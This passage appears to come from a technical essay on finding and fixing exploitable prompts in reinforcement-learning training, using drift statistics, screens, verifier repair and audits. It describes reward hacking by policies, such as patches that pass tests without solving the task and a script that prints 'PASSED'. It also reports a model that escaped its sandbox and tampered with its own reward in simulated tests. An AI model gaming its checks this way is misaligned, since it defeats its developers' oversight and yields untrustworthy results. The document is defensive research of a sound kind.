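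Later work treats drift as a sign that a question has leaked. *Detection of Known Items in Adaptive Testing with a Statistical Quality Control* (2000) argues that a question's parameters are bound to drift once many candidates know it. The paper re-estimates the parameters from live test data and checks them for change using methods from factory quality control. One is the cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations in the same direction until their total becomes suspicious. This chart suits prompts that return at long intervals with only eight rollouts each time.

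The basic check compares two linked estimates. Continuing the example, suppose a coding prompt had a difficulty of −0.1 before training and has −2.5 in the second calibration. On the original scale, the new value is 0.8 × (−2.5) + 0.4 = −1.6. The apparent drop of 2.4 therefore includes 0.9 that comes only from the change of scale. If each linked estimate has a standard error of 0.25, then

z = (−1.6 − (−0.1)) / √(0.25² + 0.25²) = −1.5 / 0.354 ≈ −4.2

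A difference this large would occur by chance in about one in 45,000 stable prompts. A threshold of ±2 would flag about 45 stable prompts in a pool of 1,000, so the developer should use a stricter one or treat the flags only as a list to inspect. The formula ignores error in the link. If B has a standard error of 0.1, including that error changes z to −4.1.

Another option is the robust z method, which NWEA's *MAP Growth Item Parameter Drift* (2021) applied to a large bank of school test questions. NWEA used tests from 2017 to 2019 to re-estimate items it had calibrated before May 2013. A robust z subtracts the median change from each item's change and divides the result by a measure of spread that ignores extreme values. A few drifting items therefore don't affect the comparison, but drift in most of the items would.

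Such checks need more data than a training run collects by itself. If the prompt's discrimination is 1 and the policy's ability is known, estimating the prompt's difficulty with a standard error of 0.25 takes 64 rollouts at a pass rate of 50% and about 150 at a pass rate of 88%. With eight rollouts in each period, the same drop of 1.5 would give a z of about −1.2. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (2026) calculates a similar limit for an online tutoring system. The typical exercise had 48 answers spread over ten periods, and its success rate would have had to jump from 50% to 92% in one period for the change to be detectable.

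The developer can therefore save compute by watching for prompts that the policy passes unexpectedly often during training and collecting extra rollouts only for those. The final test for drift should use only the extra rollouts. Otherwise, the unusual results that led the developer to select a prompt would also count as evidence that it had drifted.

### What a fall in difficulty can mean

At an ability of 0.4, the predicted pass rate is 62% with the old difficulty of −0.1 and 88% with the new one of −1.6. The difficulty may have fallen because the policy found an exploit, learned one skill faster than the rest, or memorised a solution to this prompt.

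Uneven learning is common enough to cause many false alarms. In the run that Duncun and colleagues examined, algebra improved sharply in the first 150 steps while geometry lagged. An item response model with a single ability would place the policy between the two, so algebra prompts would seem to become easier and geometry prompts harder. If many drifting prompts share a topic, the developer should try a model with separate abilities before suspecting the prompts' verifiers.

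Applying a stricter check to the same rollouts can identify an exploit, and testing a few new versions of the task, with different numbers or requirements, helps identify memorisation. The table shows the expected pass rates under the stricter check if a single cause explains the whole change.

| Cause | Original prompt | New versions |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 62% or less | 62% or less |
| Real learning | 88% | 88% |
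| Memorised solution | 88% | 62% |

An exploit can lower the first rate below 62% if the policy uses it even on tasks it could solve without it. With 64 rollouts per cell, the standard errors are between 4 and 6 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 62% from 88%. The new versions should have been about as hard as the original for an early checkpoint. Otherwise, a low pass rate might only mean that they are harder. In mathematics, a stricter check of the derivation would also reject a memorised final answer with invalid working, so memorisation and exploitation can look the same.

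In practice, the policy is likely to get better at the task and learn to exploit the reward at the same time. If the reward rate is 88% and the strict rate is 75%, it has probably done both. A rise in difficulty has other causes, such as forgetting or a length limit that cuts off longer answers.

It also helps to run a frozen outside model on the prompt in both periods. That model cannot learn, so if its pass rate changes by more than chance, the verifier, prompt format or sampling settings must have changed. Without this check, a software update that breaks a test program would look like a change in the policy.

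Anchors can also drift for good reasons. Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, treats such drift as possible evidence of what students have had a chance to learn, and notes that it is hard to decide whether to remove an outlying anchor. If a developer drops every algebra anchor because algebra improved fastest, the remaining anchors will understate the policy's progress. Developers should remove an anchor if the stricter check reveals a fault, but keep it if the drift comes from real learning, so that the ability estimate includes that learning.

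### How long each parameter lasts

The best recent evidence that difficulty estimates can last comes from a system that developers kept changing but did not train on the test questions. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied 574 evaluations of a data-analysis agent at Meta over 52 days. They fitted a Rasch model to the earlier half, used it to pick 200 of the 519 questions across the range of difficulty, and estimated the full score in the later half. The average error was 1.40 percentage points when they calibrated on four weeks of results and 1.41 when they used only the last day's 14 evaluations. For five other families of agents, the same questions and parameters gave an error of 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random questions.

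We can learn little about individual prompts from this result. If one of 200 equally weighted questions changes from a fail to a pass, the estimated score moves by only half a point, so several questions could drift without much effect on the average. She and Lin also note that the agent was fairly mature and changed little from day to day. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the policy trains on the prompts whose difficulty the developer wants to track. She and Lin advise recalibrating after any major change to the system or a lasting shift in the results on particular questions, and running the full set from time to time. This still seems sensible for a training run.

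Much less is known about how discrimination changes. Bock and colleagues found no evidence that it drifted on the physics test, even though the difficulties did. That is encouraging for tests of people, but those students did not practise on the questions for reward, as a policy does. When a policy learns an exploit that takes some skill, the fitted discrimination can double, as it did in the earlier example, from 1.5 to about 3.0.

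A change in a prompt's discrimination during training would be hard to confirm, because checkpoints from one part of a run have similar abilities. Suppose two checkpoints differ in ability by 0.3, and each attempts a prompt 64 times and passes about half the time. The standard error of the estimated discrimination is about 1.2, so even a doubling from 1.5 to 3.0 could be noise. FADE avoids this problem by fixing its loadings in advance, and Rubric Response Theory updates discrimination together with difficulty, so neither shows how much discrimination alone changes during training.

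There is almost no direct evidence on whether the guessing parameter stays the same over time. Adding one to Rubric Response Theory did not improve its predictions of the judge's verdicts (the AUC was 0.870 with it and 0.871 without it), but that comparison tests only the model's fit.

Tracking c may also fail to reveal a new exploit. Its value depends mainly on weak respondents, which in a typical calibration are small outside models or early checkpoints. These are frozen, so their pass rates stay the same after the policy learns an exploit, and a new fit that includes them could give the same c as before. The exploit changes how often the current policy's wrong answers pass, which is h in the earlier reward formula. A developer can estimate h directly with a stricter check at each stage of training.

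## Repairing, delaying or removing suspect prompts

A developer may suspect a prompt because its curve is unusually flat, its difficulty drifts, or a stricter check rejects many of the responses that passed. The developer can then repair the verifier, delay the prompt or remove it. The right choice depends first on how often such suspicions are correct.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose 3% of 10,000 prompts are exploitable. A screen catches 70% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

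| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 210 | 90 | 300 |
| Sound | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
| Total | 1,180 | 8,820 | 10,000 |

Only 210 of the 1,180 flagged prompts, or 18%, are exploitable, though a flagged prompt is still about 17 times as likely to be exploitable as an unflagged one. A developer who deleted every flagged prompt would lose more than four sound prompts for each exploitable one, and would still train on the 90 exploitable prompts that the screen missed.

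The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common exploitable prompts are, and 3% may be too low an estimate for coding. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that pass a task's tests without solving it. On 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one model succeeded on 22% and a stronger one on 58%. If 22% of the pool were exploitable, about two-thirds of the same screen's flags would be correct. These rates count any passing patch that behaves differently from the reference solution, and the models saw part of that solution. Counting only differences on inputs described in the task lowers the rates to 8% and 22%.

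A developer can measure the screen's accuracy by checking random samples of flagged and unflagged prompts. The unflagged sample must be fairly large, because 300 unflagged prompts would contain only about three exploitable ones. A second screen with the same error rates would raise the share of correct flags from 18% to 60% if its mistakes were independent of the first screen's, but two statistics computed from the same table of verdicts will often be wrong about the same prompts.

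Confirming a doubtful flag takes outside evidence about which responses are correct, because more verdicts from the same verifier won't settle it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) compares a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same verdicts in both, so training leaves the same record of prompts, responses and rewards. An alarm that uses only this record must go off equally often in the two cases. An item response model can distinguish them only by assuming that sound prompts have curves of a certain shape, so its flags are only as reliable as that assumption.

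### Reviewing flagged prompts

For a coding prompt, the reviewer can run accepted programs on hidden tests and compare their behaviour with that of a reference solution. The comparison matters because an apparent exploit may be a correct answer. Rajan's first attacker seemed to have exploited 14 tasks, but in three of them the only accepted solution was the real fix. When the stronger attacker could not see the reference solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the real fix.

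Reviewing flagged prompts by hand is slow. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of a benchmark of 731 long programming tasks. The last round of automated audits flagged 200 tasks, and 23 engineers spent 404 hours on them, about two hours per task. Of the flagged tasks, 68 were repaired, 43 were left unchanged and 89 were removed. At the same pace, 1,180 flags would take about 2,400 hours, more than a working year for one person. Short prompts like the second-largest one should take much less time.

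Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments (tasks with their tools and graders) faster than it could vet them. Every flag needed a human decision, and reward hacks and configuration errors began to outpace filtering and repair. In April the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems that included hacking and broken tasks, and readmitted them only after repair.

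Some of Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This mistake is easy to make when four out of five flags are wrong. If reviewers in the example wrongly cleared 20% of the 210 exploitable prompts that the screen flagged, 42 would return to training, in addition to the 90 that the screen missed.

Missing an exploitable prompt can be much worse than reviewing a sound one. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. A few dozen such environments among thousands of sound ones would probably do less harm, but it still makes sense to hold back the most dangerous prompts until somebody has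 reviewed them, as Anthropic did with some high-risk environments.

### Repairing the verifier

A stricter verifier is usually the best remedy, because the developer can keep the task. For the prompt that asks for the second-largest value, the developer could add a hidden test in which [4, 4, 1] must give 1. Both the careless sorting program and the one that hard-codes the three visible answers would then fail.

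Rajan accepts a repair only if the reference solution passes the new test and the known exploit fails it. Tests written by a language model often reject the reference solution, as did 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result on it. A language model that judged one set of repairs reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been fixed, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later, larger effort produced tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set.

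As a safeguard when repairing a task's instructions, Dan and colleagues have a second engineer, who has seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, write a solution from the new instructions alone. The repair goes ahead only if this solution passes the hidden tests. The procedure catches tests that require something the instructions never mention, but it can't show that wrong programs will fail the tests.

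When Rajan attacked 100 of the revised benchmark's 642 tasks, wrong patches still passed on 23 of them. One patch was a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. A repaired prompt should therefore be attacked again before it returns to training.

A stricter verifier may also reject some correct answers. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals with a deliberately faulty verifier. When the verifier rejected correct answers in one common format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually became about as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier. Accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When any response containing the word "Certainly" earned the reward, accuracy stopped improving too early. When the rewarded word was "python", accuracy fell almost to zero because the models learned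 to write code and make up its output.

A repair that rejects a few correct answers probably does less harm than the exploit it blocks, provided the policy can find another way to write a correct answer. A test that rejects every correct answer is much worse, because the policy can then earn the reward only by cheating. Anthropic lists environments that cannot be solved without cheating among the largest contributors to misaligned behaviour.

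### Postponing or removing a prompt

Postponing a prompt requires no new tests, but it helps only with some exploits. When a verifier accepts a fixed share of wrong answers, most of the harm comes while the policy is weak, so waiting until the policy can solve the task avoids much of it. If the exploit takes skill, waiting may make the policy more likely to find it.

The order of the other prompts can also affect when hacking starts. The schedules that *SimHack* selected delayed it, but starting with easy prompts could make it happen sooner. A developer who moves hundreds of hard, suspect prompts to the end of a run may accidentally create an easy-first schedule.

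Removing a faulty prompt is simple and certain to end training on it, and may be the only practical choice when nobody can write better tests. Dan and colleagues removed 33 of the 34 tasks whose tests they classified as insufficient, because their engineers did not write new ones. In one of these tasks, the tests checked only how a new cache handled errors, so a cache that never stored anything could pass.

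The main drawback of removal is that the lost prompts may not be typical of the pool. Suppose 20% of the 9,700 sound prompts are hard, and the screen wrongly flags 30% of these but only 5% of the others. The total is still 970 false flags, or 10% of the sound prompts, but removing them would lose 30% of the sound hard prompts, which a stronger policy will need later. Removal can also reduce coverage of a topic. If most of the prompts on one topic share a faulty test program, deleting them would leave little practice on that topic, while repairing the program would save them all.

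### Which faults to repair first

Some repairs make little difference to what the policy learns. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 MBPP tasks, five times with the original tests and five times with a stricter suite of about 100 tests per task. After 400 steps, the models trained with the stricter tests were only 0.2 percentage points more accurate on held-out tasks, with a one-sided 95% upper limit of 0.75 points. In the runs with the original tests, the share of rewards that were false positives stayed about the same throughout, so the policy did not seem to be learning to exploit those tests. Many of the same wrong outputs already appeared in samples taken before training. Larger models or longer runs could give a different result.

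One possible explanation, from Li and colleagues, is that a leak matters more when many prompts share it. They tested this on a problem small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with 101,706 parameters multiplied two numbers from 2 to 9, which gives 64 prompts, and answered with one of the 100 strings from 00 to 99. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. That wrong answer was sometimes different for every prompt, sometimes shared by groups of prompts, and sometimes the same for all 64. A wrong answer's universality is the share of prompts for which the verifier accepts it. The false-positive rate stayed the same because the verifier always accepted one of the 99 possible wrong answers to each prompt.

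Before reinforcement learning, the hack fraction (the share of rewarded answers that were wrong) averaged 0.128 across prompts. After training, it fell to 0.025 when each prompt had its own wrong answer, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the hack fraction rose to 0.160 and true accuracy was 84.0%. A separate experiment varied universality and the false-positive rate, each over an eightfold range. Universality explained 43% of the variance in how much the odds of a wrong answer changed relative to the correct one, while the false-positive rate explained 12%.

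The mechanism is that all the prompts train the same weights. Suppose m of the 64 prompts accept the wrong answer 37, and the model passes each prompt with probability V. In a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the answer 37 has an average advantage of 1 − V on a prompt that accepts it and −V on one that rejects it. If the model gives this answer equally often on every prompt, and training on one prompt affects all the others equally, the total push on 37 is proportional to

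m(1 − V) − (64 − m)V = 64(u − V)

where u = m/64 is the universality. With a pass rate of 0.5 and 16 accepting prompts, the push is −16, so training makes the answer rarer. With 48 accepting prompts it is +16, and the answer spreads. The threshold rises with the pass rate, so the same wrong answer can spread early in training and decline later. This is another argument for postponing a suspect prompt, although Li and colleagues did not test postponement.

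In a test of whether shared weights were responsible, each prompt had its own copy of the network, and universality had almost no effect. The simple formula is only a rough guide, however. A version of it correctly predicted the direction of the influence from other prompts in 53% of 672 checks, little better than chance. Accuracy rose to 70% when the prediction used how often the model gave the wrong answer on each prompt and how strongly the prompts affected one another.

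The results also depended on the learning rate. At the main learning rate, the ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer ended with hack fractions between 0.02 and 0.56. Their median was 0.11, slightly below the starting value, so the increase in the average to 0.160 is weak evidence that hacking grew. At three times the main rate, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average. At ten times the main rate, even wrong answers accepted on a single prompt became more common. Greater universality led to more hacking at every learning rate where training converged, but did not always raise it above its starting level.

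Li and colleagues then compared two repairs to a verifier that accepted two wrong answers on each of 64 prompts, one shared by all the prompts and one specific to each. One repair removed the shared answer, and the other removed the specific answers. Each fixed 64 errors, so an audit that counts errors would rate them equally. At the main learning rate, removing the shared answer gave 98.7% accuracy and removing the specific ones gave 90.9%. At three times that rate, the gap grew to 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the training curves would not have shown which repair was better. Most of the 8-point gap at the main rate also appeared in a policy with separate parameters for each prompt, so the evidence that sharing weights matters depends on the result at the higher rate.

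The experiment used a tiny model with planted errors, and a real exploit is a method rather than one fixed string, but the result still supports repairing shared test programs first. Dan and colleagues found such a fault in their benchmark, where an agent could replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" and get full credit without editing the source code. Applying each patch to a clean copy of the system before grading closed this loophole for every task.

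A developer could estimate universality by trying each exploit found in review on a random sample of other prompts. A rigged test function that works on 90 of 100 prompts should be dealt with before a missing test for repeated numbers. *SimHack*'s influence ranking could help order the rest. Another reason not to delete sound prompts carelessly is that they discourage exploits. If an exploit works on 16 of 64 prompts, deleting 16 of the others raises its universality from 25% to 33%.

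The table gives a reasonable order of preference, although nobody has compared these remedies in matched runs.

| What the review finds | First choice | If that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in a shared test program | Pause all affected prompts and repair the program | Remove the affected prompts |
| A gap in one prompt's tests | Add a hidden test and attack the prompt again | Postpone or remove it |
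| A leak that mainly helps weak policies | Repair it if that is cheap | Postpone the prompt until the policy can solve it |
| An exploit that takes skill | Repair it before training on the prompt | Remove the prompt |
| A task with no acceptable correct answer | Correct the task or its tests | Remove the prompt |
| No fault under a stricter check | Keep the prompt | Review it again if the policy's results change |

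### Correcting the policy during training

A developer can also keep a faulty prompt and penalise the rollouts that a detector identifies as hacks. When Khalifa and colleagues did this with their arithmetic puzzle, the model kept improving at the real task. Stronger penalties cut its hacking rate on other coding problems, from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

The policy may learn hacks that the detector misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments and found that penalising or filtering detected hacks left high rates of undetected ones. In one environment, nearly all the remaining hacks were of a kind the detector couldn't identify.

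Moya and colleagues instead use audits, which reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Their method calculates which adjustment to the weights would make the audited hacks less likely, then removes the part of that adjustment that would change the overall acceptance rate. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct response, so if hacks become rarer and the acceptance rate stays the same, correct responses must become more common.

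The test of the method used a 0.5-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint that was correct only for those digits. With ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of responses were correct. Auditing every accepted response raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

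That is an impressive recovery from partial information, but every prompt had the same loophole, so any audited hack was informative about the others. A pool with many unrelated exploits would probably need more audits. If half of 2,000 rollouts pass at each step, auditing a quarter of those that pass means 250 checks per step, which is easy with hidden tests but impractical for human readers.

### Testing whether a screen helps

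Researchers could test whether an item-based screen is worth using by training the same policy on several versions of the prompt pool. In the example with 1,180 flags, the runs would differ only in which prompts the researchers leave out.

| Run | Prompts removed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Shows the hacking rate without a screen |
| Flagged | The 1,180 flagged prompts | Tests the screen |
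| Random | 1,180 prompts chosen at random | Controls for the smaller pool |
| Matched | 1,180 unflagged prompts with the same initial pass rates as the flagged ones | Controls for the loss of easy or hard prompts |
| Audited | The 1,180 prompts with the most false passes in a direct check | Shows whether the item model adds anything |

Rajan's results show why the matched run is needed. Across 134 published AI systems, pass rates were 28.6 points higher on tasks that the stronger attacker could exploit than on other tasks of similar rated difficulty. Most of this gap arose because the exploitable tasks were easier to pass by any means, rather than because weak tests had inflated the scores. Random sets of tasks, matched on difficulty and on whether the attacker could pass them by any means, reached the same gap 9% of the time. Combining three rounds of attacks left a real but modest effect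 from weak tests.

Before training in the audited run, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false passes during training. An item model that needs hundreds of rollouts per prompt should predict false passes better than this, or work where no stricter tests exist.

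All runs should use the same number of steps and rollouts, the same seeds and at least two learning rates. Researchers should measure true accuracy on held-out prompts with strict tests. They should measure hacking on a separate set of confirmed exploitable prompts that no run has trained on. If they measured it on the training prompts, hacking would appear to fall in the flagged run because that run has fewer prompts to hack.

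The final tests should also differ from the evidence behind the screen, so that they can catch exploits the screen misses. Somebody should also read a sample of the disagreements. Zhang classified all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward but failed the stricter tests, and confirmed only 48% as wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in those tests.

Hacking rates vary too much between runs for a few seeds to be enough to compare average rates reliably. In Li and colleagues' ten runs with a fully shared wrong answer, the standard deviation of the hack fraction was about 0.16. At that level, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of 10 percentage points, and with 20 runs each it would still be 5 points. Accuracy varies less, but with five seeds, Zhang could not reliably detect gaps smaller than about 1.5 points.

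Researchers should therefore decide before training what counts as success. A sensible rule would require the flagged run to show clearly less hacking than the matched run, without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy, such as the 1.5 points that Zhang set in advance. If the screen passes, researchers could measure how much is lost by removing flagged prompts with a further run that repairs the exploitable ones and keeps the sound ones.
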